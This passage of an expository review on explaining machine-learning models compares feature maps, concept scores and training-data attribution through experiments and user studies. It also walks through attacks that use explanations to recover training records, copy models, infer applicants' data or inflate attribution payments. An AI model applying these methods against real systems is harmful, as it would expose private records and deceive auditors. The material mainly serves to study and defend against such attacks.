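The third measures false alarms. It again uses images with the signal, and compares the two networks' maps. A high score is bad here too, because the map would make a sound network look faulty. A variant compares the normal network's map with the ideal map of the signal. For the tag on hand X-rays, the average scores were:

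| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty network and ideal map, tag present | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Faulty and normal network, tag absent | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Faulty and normal network, tag present | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Normal network and ideal map, tag present | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

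Guided backpropagation is a gradient method that discards negative values as it works back through the network.

All four methods highlighted the tag when it was in the image and the network relied on it, but they also highlighted it in networks that did not use it. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient maps of normal networks resembled the ideal map of the tag slightly more than those of faulty networks did (0.76 versus 0.71). Some of this similarity may come from the index itself, because the ideal map of a small tag is mostly blank and will resemble other mostly blank maps. Even so, a highlighted tag gives an engineer only weak evidence that the network relies on it. Adding the tag to clean images, as Adebayo and colleagues did to sort their networks, would give stronger evidence, but only an engineer who already suspected the tag would know to run that test.

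The blur was much harder to detect. On hand X-rays, the faulty networks' maps scored only 0.13 to 0.21 against the ideal map, even though the blur was in the image and the networks relied on it.

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps do not reveal an unknown signal, but the cause-for-concern scores don't clearly support this. For three of the four methods, the scores were 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak similarity on the paper's scale, so the faulty networks' maps of clean images did differ from those of normal networks. The conclusion still seems right to me in practice, because the engineer has only one network and no sound copy to compare it with, and an unusual map of a hand doesn't necessarily look wrong. Maps from two sound networks might also differ this much if trained from different random seeds.

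### Concept scores and influence rankings

The concept method, TCAV, tests a network for concepts that an analyst chooses. The analyst collects pictures that show a concept and finds the direction in the network's activations that separates them from other pictures. The score measures how sensitive the network's prediction of a class is to changes along that direction. For the hand X-rays, the ordinary concepts were regions that a radiologist inspects, such as the wrist and the finger joints.

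When the analyst included the tag or the stripes among the concepts, TCAV's scores showed that the network relied on them. The scores did not reveal the blur, even when she tested for it. When she tested only the ordinary concepts, a statistical test could not distinguish the faulty networks' scores from those of normal networks. However, TCAV raised fewer false alarms than the feature maps.

To rank the training images by influence, Adebayo and colleagues applied influence functions to a linear model that imitated the network, because influence estimates can be inaccurate for deep networks. The linear model's outputs had a correlation of 0.87 with the network's. The rankings therefore have the same gap as other last-layer methods. Representer points and TracIn ranked the images similarly, with average correlations of 0.88 and 0.76.

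When the test image contained the signal, more of the top-ranked training images for a faulty network contained it too. An engineer who already suspected the tag could therefore confirm it. However, the experiment's score for the rankings was the share of top training images that belonged to the test image's true class. That share rose for the faulty networks, probably because the tag makes all the images in the marked class look alike to the network. An engineer who used this common check would have become more confident in a faulty network. On images without the signal, the check did not distinguish faulty networks from normal ones.

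### What 200 people recommended

Similarity scores do not show what people would notice, so Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 participants. About half had trained a machine learning model before. Each participant assessed a dog-breed classifier and rated how likely they were to recommend it for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some saw SmoothGrad maps, concept scores or influence rankings, and others saw only the predictions. The researchers told one group about possible spurious signals and did not tell the other. The median ratings were:

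| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Faulty model, not told | Faulty model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Among participants who had not been warned, all three kinds of explanation lowered the faulty model's rating from 4 to 3, a statistically significant difference in each case. But 3 is the middle of the scale, so the typical participant did not reject the model. Among those who had been warned, only the group shown concept scores rejected it, with a median rating of 2. Concept scores come with names, which probably makes them easier to connect with a warning than a heatmap or a row of dog photographs.

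The influence group's rating of 3 for the faulty model is weak evidence that they noticed anything, because they also gave the normal model a 3. The SmoothGrad group lowered its rating from 4 to 3, which could mean that the maps helped a little, but medians on a five-point scale are coarse. Participants who received the warning but no explanation rated the faulty model higher than the normal one.

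These results count against both kinds of explanation. A feature map can highlight a tag only if the image contains one, and may highlight it even when the network ignores it. An influence ranking can retrieve tagged images, but someone still has to notice the tag and realise that it matters. Adebayo and colleagues advise engineers to apply either method to an input that contains the suspected signal, but engineers can do this only if they already suspect one.

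### Why the red square was easier to find

The red square seems to contradict this advice, since the retrieved training images revealed it even though the misclassified sheep had no square. One difference is that Bacha and George began with a specific mistake, which gave them a reason to search the training images for something odd, while the participants in the dog-breed study had to judge a whole model. A bright red square is also out of place in a photograph of a sheep, whereas real X-rays have many kinds of markings, and a radiographer's tag could easily pass for one of them.

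The score used for the influence rankings may also have understated how informative they were. A reader might spot the tag in a ranking full of tagged X-rays, but the score is based only on the X-rays' classes, and such a ranking counts as a good sign. I therefore give more weight to the user study than to this score. Training examples can reveal an unknown cue, particularly when an analyst is investigating an error, but the study gives no reason to expect people to recognise it reliably.

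All of these experiments used images. Adebayo and colleagues caution that the results may not carry over to other kinds of data.

### Accuracy with heatmaps and similar examples

A person may also use an explanation to decide whether to accept one prediction. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) tested this with 320 lay users. Each user saw an image, the classifier's label and its confidence, and decided whether the label was correct. Some also saw a heatmap, and others saw the three most similar training images from the predicted class. One type of heatmap came from a program that marks the most prominent object without using the classifier.

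| What users saw besides the label | Everyday objects and animals (ImageNet) | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Confidence and Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Confidence and Extremal Perturbation, another feature map | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Confidence and map of the prominent object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Confidence and three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, users shown similar images did significantly better than users shown Grad-CAM or the map of the prominent object. On dog breeds, showing users similar images or Extremal Perturbation made them significantly less accurate than showing them only the classifier's confidence. When a classifier confuses two breeds, the closest photographs of the wrong breed probably look much like the dog in question, which would persuade people to accept the mistake.

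The researchers made these tests hard on purpose. The classifier was wrong on two-thirds of the images in the pool, and half of those errors were on adversarial images, which the researchers had altered slightly to fool it. Someone who rejected every label would therefore be right 67% of the time, more often than any of the groups was on dog breeds.

Nguyen and colleagues therefore also estimated accuracy for unaltered images in their usual proportions. On ImageNet, the classifier alone reached about 81% by accepting or rejecting labels according to a confidence threshold. Users with only the confidence score reached 85%, and users with heatmaps scored up to 4 points higher than that. But the map of the prominent object also helped, so at least some of the benefit came from drawing attention to the object rather than from explaining the classifier. On dog breeds, the classifier alone was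 more accurate than users with confidence scores or heatmaps.

The usual computational tests of heatmaps would not have predicted these results. One checks whether the map's brightest point lies inside a box that a person drew around the object. Nguyen and colleagues found that scores on such tests correlated poorly with people's accuracy when they used the maps.

In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) asked 288 people to accept or reject eight loan applications. The participants worked alone, with a model's prediction, or with a prediction and one of four explanations: SHAP scores, three similar past applications, an if-then rule, or counterfactuals. The model was right on 83% of its test cases, but the researchers included three applications it got wrong among the eight to see whether people would follow it too readily.

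Cau and Spano expected SHAP to produce the most accurate decisions, but it did not improve accuracy over the other conditions. Counterfactuals improved overall accuracy. They also made people rely more on the model and find the task easier when its prediction was correct. The best result therefore came from a feature-centric explanation, but one that describes altered applications instead of scoring the features.

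Neither experiment provides much evidence about training data attribution, because both used training examples selected by similarity, not by their effect on the prediction. The loan study also gave participants the model's predictions for the similar applications rather than their recorded outcomes, so participants could not have discovered a wrong label. Earlier comparisons that Cau and Spano review also conflict. In one, on predicting income, similar examples helped people when the model was right, while feature scores tended to make them trust it too much when it was wrong. In another, on stock trading, examples led to more overreliance than feature scores did when the model was confident but wrong.

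### Understanding and preference

People can make better decisions even if they don't understand the model. A person can correctly reject "sheep" because she knows what a sheep looks like, without knowing why the classifier chose that label. Asking her to predict the classifier's next output would test her understanding more directly.

*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants studied a classifier's decisions on 15 images in three sessions, with a short test after each. One of the tasks was to distinguish huskies from wolves. Some participants saw feature maps along with the images, and a control group saw maps that contained no information about the classifier. The uninformative maps made people worse at predicting its decisions, so even an irrelevant explanation can do harm. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes the evidence on whether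 explanations help users as mixed, and notes that researchers still rely much more on computational scores than on studies with people.

How easy people find an explanation to understand is a poor guide to either result. In the loan study, participants rated counterfactuals, the explanations that improved their decisions, as less understandable. They also ranked the explanations as more important to their decisions than the model's prediction, confidence and accuracy, and below only the applicant's own details. People can therefore consider an explanation important even if it doesn't make them more accurate.

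### What developers want from training data attribution

The people most likely to use training data attribution are those who can change the data. Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues (2024), in *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI*, interviewed ten people who worked with machine learning outside academia, six of them developers. None of the ten had heard of training data attribution. The four who only used machine learning systems were generally not interested in the training data or had no time to examine it. The developers spent much of their time on the data, because they often used standard models and traced most faults to the data. They described missing entries, wrong labels, outdated records and measurements in the wrong units. *Exploring Practitioner Perspectives On Training Data Attribution Explanations* (2023), an interview report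 from the same research group, also found that users and developers had different priorities, although both liked the idea of learning about a model through its data.

The group then surveyed 31 people who had developed models. Participants imagined that they were debugging a bird classifier and a credit-scoring model, and saw one wrong prediction from each. An interface let them choose what to learn about the training data:

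| Choice | Options, with the share of responses |
|---|---|
| What happens to the training examples | more weight 39%, removal 38%, a different label 23% |
| How to measure the effect | loss 48%, probability of the true class 26%, probability of the predicted class 26% |
| How many examples to see | ten 64%, three to nine 36%, one or two 0% |

Only the preference for ten examples was statistically significant. Ten was also the maximum, so some participants might have wanted more. Most research on training data attribution estimates how removing a single example changes the loss, and nobody in the survey chose that combination.

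The participants' reasons are more informative than the percentages. Their choices depended on what they thought had caused the error. Someone who suspected a bad label wanted to change or remove it, while someone who thought the training set had too few birds of one species wanted more data. An influence score cannot directly show what data to add, because it ranks only examples already in the training set. Participants also wanted to examine groups of similar errors, since one wrong prediction might not be typical of the underlying problem.

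The survey measured what developers wanted, not whether they could use it to find a fault. Developers who start from a hypothesis are in a better position than the participants in the dog-breed study, who were not warned. But these developers may choose examples that fit their hypothesis and miss another cause.

### Describing the whole training set

A description of the training data can also help people notice a fault they didn't already suspect. Anik and Bunt wrote descriptions of how the data were collected, whom they represented, what they were suitable for and what problems they had. They interviewed 17 people about an early version, then tested a revised version with 27 people, including experts and people with no technical background.

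Each participant read descriptions of four systems. The descriptions for bail decisions and facial expression recognition contained obvious warning signs, such as small samples and unbalanced demographics. The other two, for university admissions and speaker recognition, described fairly balanced data. Participants trusted the systems with balanced data more (a median of 31 against 26.5 on a scale from 6 to 42) and judged them fairer (22.5 against 17.5 on a scale from 4 to 28). The ratings did not differ significantly by expertise. Eighteen of the 27 participants named the demographic information as the most influential part.

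The comparison does not isolate the effect of the descriptions. The warning signs always appeared with the same two systems, and people may trust an algorithm that recommends bail less than one that recognises voices, whatever its training data. The study also had no group without descriptions. The interviews are better evidence that people used the content of the descriptions. Several participants identified likely biases from the demographic charts, and one said he would doubt an admissions system if only 1% of its data came from his country.

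However, five participants said that the mere presence of a description increased their trust. A company could benefit from that reaction without improving its data. In *Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI*, Anik and Bunt (2026) argue that designers should plan for unintended effects of explanations instead of waiting for user studies to reveal them.

The warning signs in the 2021 study were also much easier to find than a hospital tag because the descriptions stated them outright, which means someone already had to know about the problems. A reader can learn from such a description that a group is underrepresented, but must still test the model to find out whether its predictions for that group are worse.

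## What each kind of explanation costs, requires and allows

The choice of explanation depends on what a person can obtain, afford and change, as well as on what she wants to know. An applicant usually sees only her own application and the lender's answer. The lender's developer has the parameters, the training file and the hardware to train the model again. The two families compare as follows:

| | Feature-centric explanation | Data-centric explanation |
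|---|---|---|
| Access | Often only queries to the model; some methods need gradients | Training records with gradients or checkpoints, or the means to retrain |
| Computing | Usually one to a few thousand runs of the trained model per prediction | From one gradient per training record to thousands of training runs |
| Action | Change the application | Correct, remove or collect training records |
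| Disclosure | Can reveal the model and, less directly, who was in the training data | Can show other people's records outright |
| Stability | Differs between equally accurate models; the model's owner can manipulate it | Differs between training runs; people who supply data can manipulate it |

### Access

LIME and searches for counterfactuals need only the model's outputs for inputs the analyst chooses. SHAP also needs background cases, and permutation importance needs labelled cases. Gradient methods need the parameters, or a service that returns gradients. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), a review of 25 attacks that use explanations, points out that people use "black-box" both for a service that returns only a label and for one that returns a full gradient with every answer. Both services hide the parameters, but the second gives an outsider far more information about the model.

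Influence functions need the parameters, the loss and the training records. TracIn also needs checkpoints from training, so a developer who kept only the finished model has to train it again.

Brandsæter and Glad's method for scoring groups of records requires someone to retrain the model on chosen groups, but the analyst doesn't have to inspect the records or the algorithm. A bank could do the retraining itself and send an outside auditor only the resulting predictions. The auditor would then have to trust that the bank had left out the groups she named.

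### Computing

Counting gradients gives a comparison that does not depend on hardware. Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, trained one network for 50 passes through 10,000 shoppers' records. That takes 500,000 gradients, one per record per pass. For a network like this, the approximate work is:

| Method | First prediction explained | Each later prediction |
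|---|---|---|
| Gradient with respect to the input | 1 gradient | 1 gradient |
| LIME with 5,000 random points | 5,000 runs of the model | 5,000 runs of the model |
| Gradient similarity with every training record | 10,001 gradients | 1 gradient, if the program stored the others |
| MAGIC | at least 500,000 gradients | at least 500,000 gradients |
| Exact Shapley values for seven groups of records | 32 million gradients | 128 runs of stored models |
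| Leave-one-out effect of every record | 5 billion gradients | 10,000 runs of stored models |

The figure for groups assumes 128 training runs, each on half of the records on average. Brandsæter and Glad note that these can run in parallel. If the developer tuned the original model's settings, each run also needs its own tuning, which the table doesn't include.

Exact retraining is practical when the model is small. For logistic regression on 2,000 records, Shokri and colleagues could retrain without each record in turn and finish an experiment within a few hours. This was faster than their influence-function program, so they had no need to accept an estimate. LIME took them a few seconds per explanation. Those timings are several years old, and large models take much longer. At the speed Kowal and colleagues reported for influence functions on a language model with seven billion parameters,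 scoring a million fine-tuning examples would take 13 days. Methods that explain only the last layer, such as DualXDA, avoid most of this computation.

Feature methods can also require a lot of computation. Fernández-Loría and colleagues note that the early Shapley method that retrains the model on subsets of the features can take hours to explain a single prediction, and reportedly handles only about 200 features.

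### Changing the application or the training data

Suppose importance scores rank annual income and loan amount as the two main reasons an applicant was refused credit. Fernández-Loría and colleagues point out that she still doesn't know whether changing one of them would be enough, whether she must change both, or whether even changing both would fail. Their own method gives three separate answers for one applicant. The system would approve the credit without the loan amount, without the annual income, or without the two figures that give her credit-score range.

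"Without" generally means replacing the real value with a default, so these answers show which fields matter but not how much she would have to change them. To find that out, the lender has to search over values, as in the earlier example of the bank that would have approved the application at an income of £45,000.

A developer, unlike an applicant, can change the training data, which may make refusals easier to reverse for everyone. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Training Samples on Explanations* describes an algorithm for finding training records that raise the cost of recourse, meaning the size of the change that refused applicants need to make. The algorithm takes a training step on one record, estimates how much the average cost has changed, and adds this to the record's score. Using 1,000 German credit applications and a smaller diabetes dataset, the researchers removed between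 1% and 30% of the training records, starting with the highest scores, and retrained the model. The average cost fell in almost every test, whereas removing random records, or the records that contributed most to accuracy, often raised it.

The classifier also became less accurate, but the drop was smaller than when the records most useful for accuracy were removed. A lender should therefore treat the ranking as a list of records to inspect. If a record shows a genuine default, deleting it makes approval easier by removing evidence of a real risk from the training data.

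Scores for groups can also show what data to collect. Brandsæter and Glad tested this on a model that uses the water height at five points along a ship to predict how strongly waves bend the hull amidships. Designers care most about the largest loads. The data came from simulations of 33 sea states, each defined by the height and period of the waves, and the training set was limited to 10,000 cases.

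They first calculated how much each sea state's data improved the 1,000 largest predictions in an initial dataset. They then drew new training cases in proportion to those Shapley values. One baseline drew equally from all sea states. The other trained a separate model for each sea state on 10,000 cases from that state alone. The test used 3,300 extreme cases from simulations of 50 years in the North Atlantic, and the results are averages over 100 repetitions:

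| How they chose the training data | Squared error, random forest | Squared error, ten nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Equally from all sea states | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Only from the sea state being predicted | 1.02 | 1.16 |
| In proportion to Shapley values | 0.74 | 0.67 |

Compared with equal sampling, using the Shapley values cut the error by about a quarter for one model and a third for the other. This is good evidence that group scores can guide data collection, but neither baseline was designed for extreme loads, so some of the gain may come from sampling rough seas more often. A tougher baseline would sample each sea state according to how many of the 1,000 largest predictions came from it, which requires no Shapley values. The improvement was also uneven. In sea state 32, the random forest did better when it trained only on that state's data.

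### What an explanation discloses

If a lender explains a refusal by showing the applicant the five past loans that most influenced the decision, it reveals other borrowers' finances to her. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls this a direct breach of the training data's privacy.

It also lets an outsider check whether a particular person is in the file. A training record often influences its own prediction, so someone who already has the record can submit it and see whether it comes back as part of the explanation. If it does, there is no doubt. Shokri and colleagues tried this on logistic regression models, using exact retraining to find the influential records. They also tried to recover the training set without having any of its records to begin with:

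| Dataset | Features | Training records | Records that appear in their own top five | Records recovered from nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of dogs and fish | 2,048 | 1,800 | 24% | 1,790 |
| Census records (Adult) | 104 | 2,000 | 21% | about 92 |
| Diabetic hospital patients | 127 | 2,000 | 63% | about 81 |

Random queries recover few records, because the same outliers keep appearing. The attack therefore moves to inputs where the records it has already found have no influence. In logistic regression, each record's influence is zero on a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the space around it. Each record found therefore removes one dimension from the space left to search, and the search ends when no dimensions are left. This is why the attack recovered nearly all of the photographs, which had more features than there were records, but only about as many census records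 as there were features. A second attack, which submits the records already recovered as new queries, also recovered large parts of the datasets with fewer features.

Unusual people are often more exposed. For hospital patients under ten, their own record was the top explanation for their prediction 61% of the time, compared with 33% for all patients, although each training set had only about four such children. But in the census data, people under 20 almost never appeared as their own top explanation, probably because nearly all of them had low incomes and the model could predict this without relying on any one of them.

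Feature scores can also leak membership, but less directly. Training tends to push the decision boundary away from the training records, so the model's gradients are often smaller there. Shokri and colleagues used this difference to identify training records in two datasets with hundreds or thousands of features. The attack failed on images and on the census and diabetes data. An attack using LIME's scores did no better than guessing, but the test was small, and plain gradients also failed on one of its two datasets.

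Later attacks weaken the case that LIME is safe. In one that Oksuz and colleagues review, the attacker alters an image's pixels in order of importance and tracks how the model's confidence falls. Tested with seven feature methods, including LIME and SHAP, the attack identified 2.2% to 3.7% of the training images while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of the others. A version that used no explanations also beat older attacks, so the explanations account for only part of the attack's success.

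Feature explanations also reveal the model. For a linear model, one gradient contains all the weights. Counterfactuals help an applicant most, but they also show where the decision changes, which is useful to someone who wants to copy or game the model. Oksuz and colleagues cite an attack on a census model in which 1,000 queries were enough to build a copy that agreed with the original about 93% of the time.

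An applicant's own SHAP report is sensitive too. In a linear model, anyone who knows the weight and the average for income can work out the applicant's income from its SHAP score. Oksuz and colleagues describe similar attacks on nonlinear models, and conclude that no type of explanation is always unsafe. Their conclusion is fair, but printing someone else's record reveals it without any attack. A lender that wants to explain decisions by training data can instead publish scores for large groups of records.

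### Stability

Equally accurate models can differ in which input features matter most to their predictions. In *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, Bensmail (2026) trained 10,000 logistic regression models to distinguish tumours from normal tissue by gene activity, one for each combination of 100 random splits of the patients and 100 strengths of the penalty on large weights. The most and least penalised models differed in average accuracy by only 0.21 percentage points. Yet the gene HMGCS2 was among the 50 most important in 73 of 100 splits under a strong penalty and in none under a weak one. Another gene, CCK, was among the top 50 in 2 splits under the strong penalty and 87 under the weak one.

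Averaging scores over many models did not solve the problem. Bensmail simulated 50 researchers who each tried a conventional range of penalties and reported the 50 genes with the highest average scores. HMGCS2 appeared in none of their lists. A researcher who publishes such a list as a biological finding should show how it changes with the penalty.

Training data scores can change between runs for a similar reason. In the small image classifier that Vary and colleagues studied, outputs varied more between training runs than between subsets of the data, so the records that appear to matter may depend on which run the analyst explains.

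Both kinds of score can also be manipulated, but usually by different people. The model's owner can deceive an auditor who uses LIME, because LIME's random points often look unlike real applications. Shokri and colleagues cite work showing that a biased model can detect these points and answer them fairly.

If training data scores determine how much data suppliers are paid, the suppliers have a motive to manipulate the scores. *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (2024) describes an attack that needs only queries to the model. The supplier submits slightly altered records that the model treats as outliers, because many attribution methods give outliers high scores. In tests on images and text, the attack increased the supplier's payment by 185% to 643%. *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* (Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri, 2024) also describes efficient ways to tamper with influence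 scores for logistic regression. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (2026) notes that research on attribution rarely considers participants who cheat.

### A refused applicant

The lender should first compute a counterfactual restricted to things the applicant can change. Suppose this shows that the model would approve £16,000 instead of the £20,000 she requested. The lender can tell her this without showing her any other customer's record.

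The counterfactual does not explain why the model sets its cutoff there, or whether it learned that cutoff from faulty records. It also does not show whether the smaller loan would be useful to her. To confirm the answer, the lender should put the altered application through the whole lending system, because other models or rules may affect the decision. Fields that depend on the loan amount, such as the monthly repayment, must change with it. The lender needs to repeat the test if it retrains the model before she reapplies.

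### A developer tracing an error

A developer who knows the correct answer for one wrong prediction should first rank the training records by their influence on the loss for that prediction, using a gradient method if retraining takes too much compute. The developer should also include near-duplicates of the top records, since their individual scores may be low.

A ranking of training records by influence does not show how a bad value got into a record. In *From XAI to XEE*, Missier, Torlone and colleagues (2025) connect influence scores to a log of every data preparation step. In their example, a network predicts whether a passenger survived the *Titanic*, and TracIn ranks a girl's record as the most influential for one prediction. The log shows that her age was missing and that the preparation script had filled in the median. One faulty line in such a script could affect hundreds of records,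 so correcting only the top-ranked record might achieve little.

Missier and colleagues did not check whether the girl's record influenced the prediction. The developer can check by correcting the suspect records, retraining with several random seeds and seeing whether the error disappears. She should compare these models with ones retrained on the uncorrected file using the same seeds, because the error may come and go by chance.

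### An auditor looking for a proxy

Suppose an auditor suspects that a lender's model penalises applicants for their country of birth, even though this is not one of its inputs. She should first compute feature scores for real applications and average them by country of birth. This requires only queries to the model, some background cases and a record of where the applicants were born. She should then investigate the columns whose average scores differ most between countries, considering related columns together in case they share one signal.

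She cannot tell from the scores whether those columns carry information about the country or merely reflect differences in, say, debt that would matter for any applicant. She also cannot tell which past loans led the model to use them. Shapley values for groups of loans can help identify those loans, if the lender is willing to retrain the model.

If she can predict the country from the suspect columns, as in the loan simulation, she still has to test whether the model uses that information. Suppose applicants from country A score four points lower on average than applicants from country C. She gives each applicant from A the suspect values of an otherwise similar applicant from C and runs the model again. If the gap shrinks to one point, those columns account for about three of the four points. Whether the lender may use them anyway depends on the law and on how well they predict repayment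 within each country. She can check how well they predict repayment only against the outcomes of past loans.
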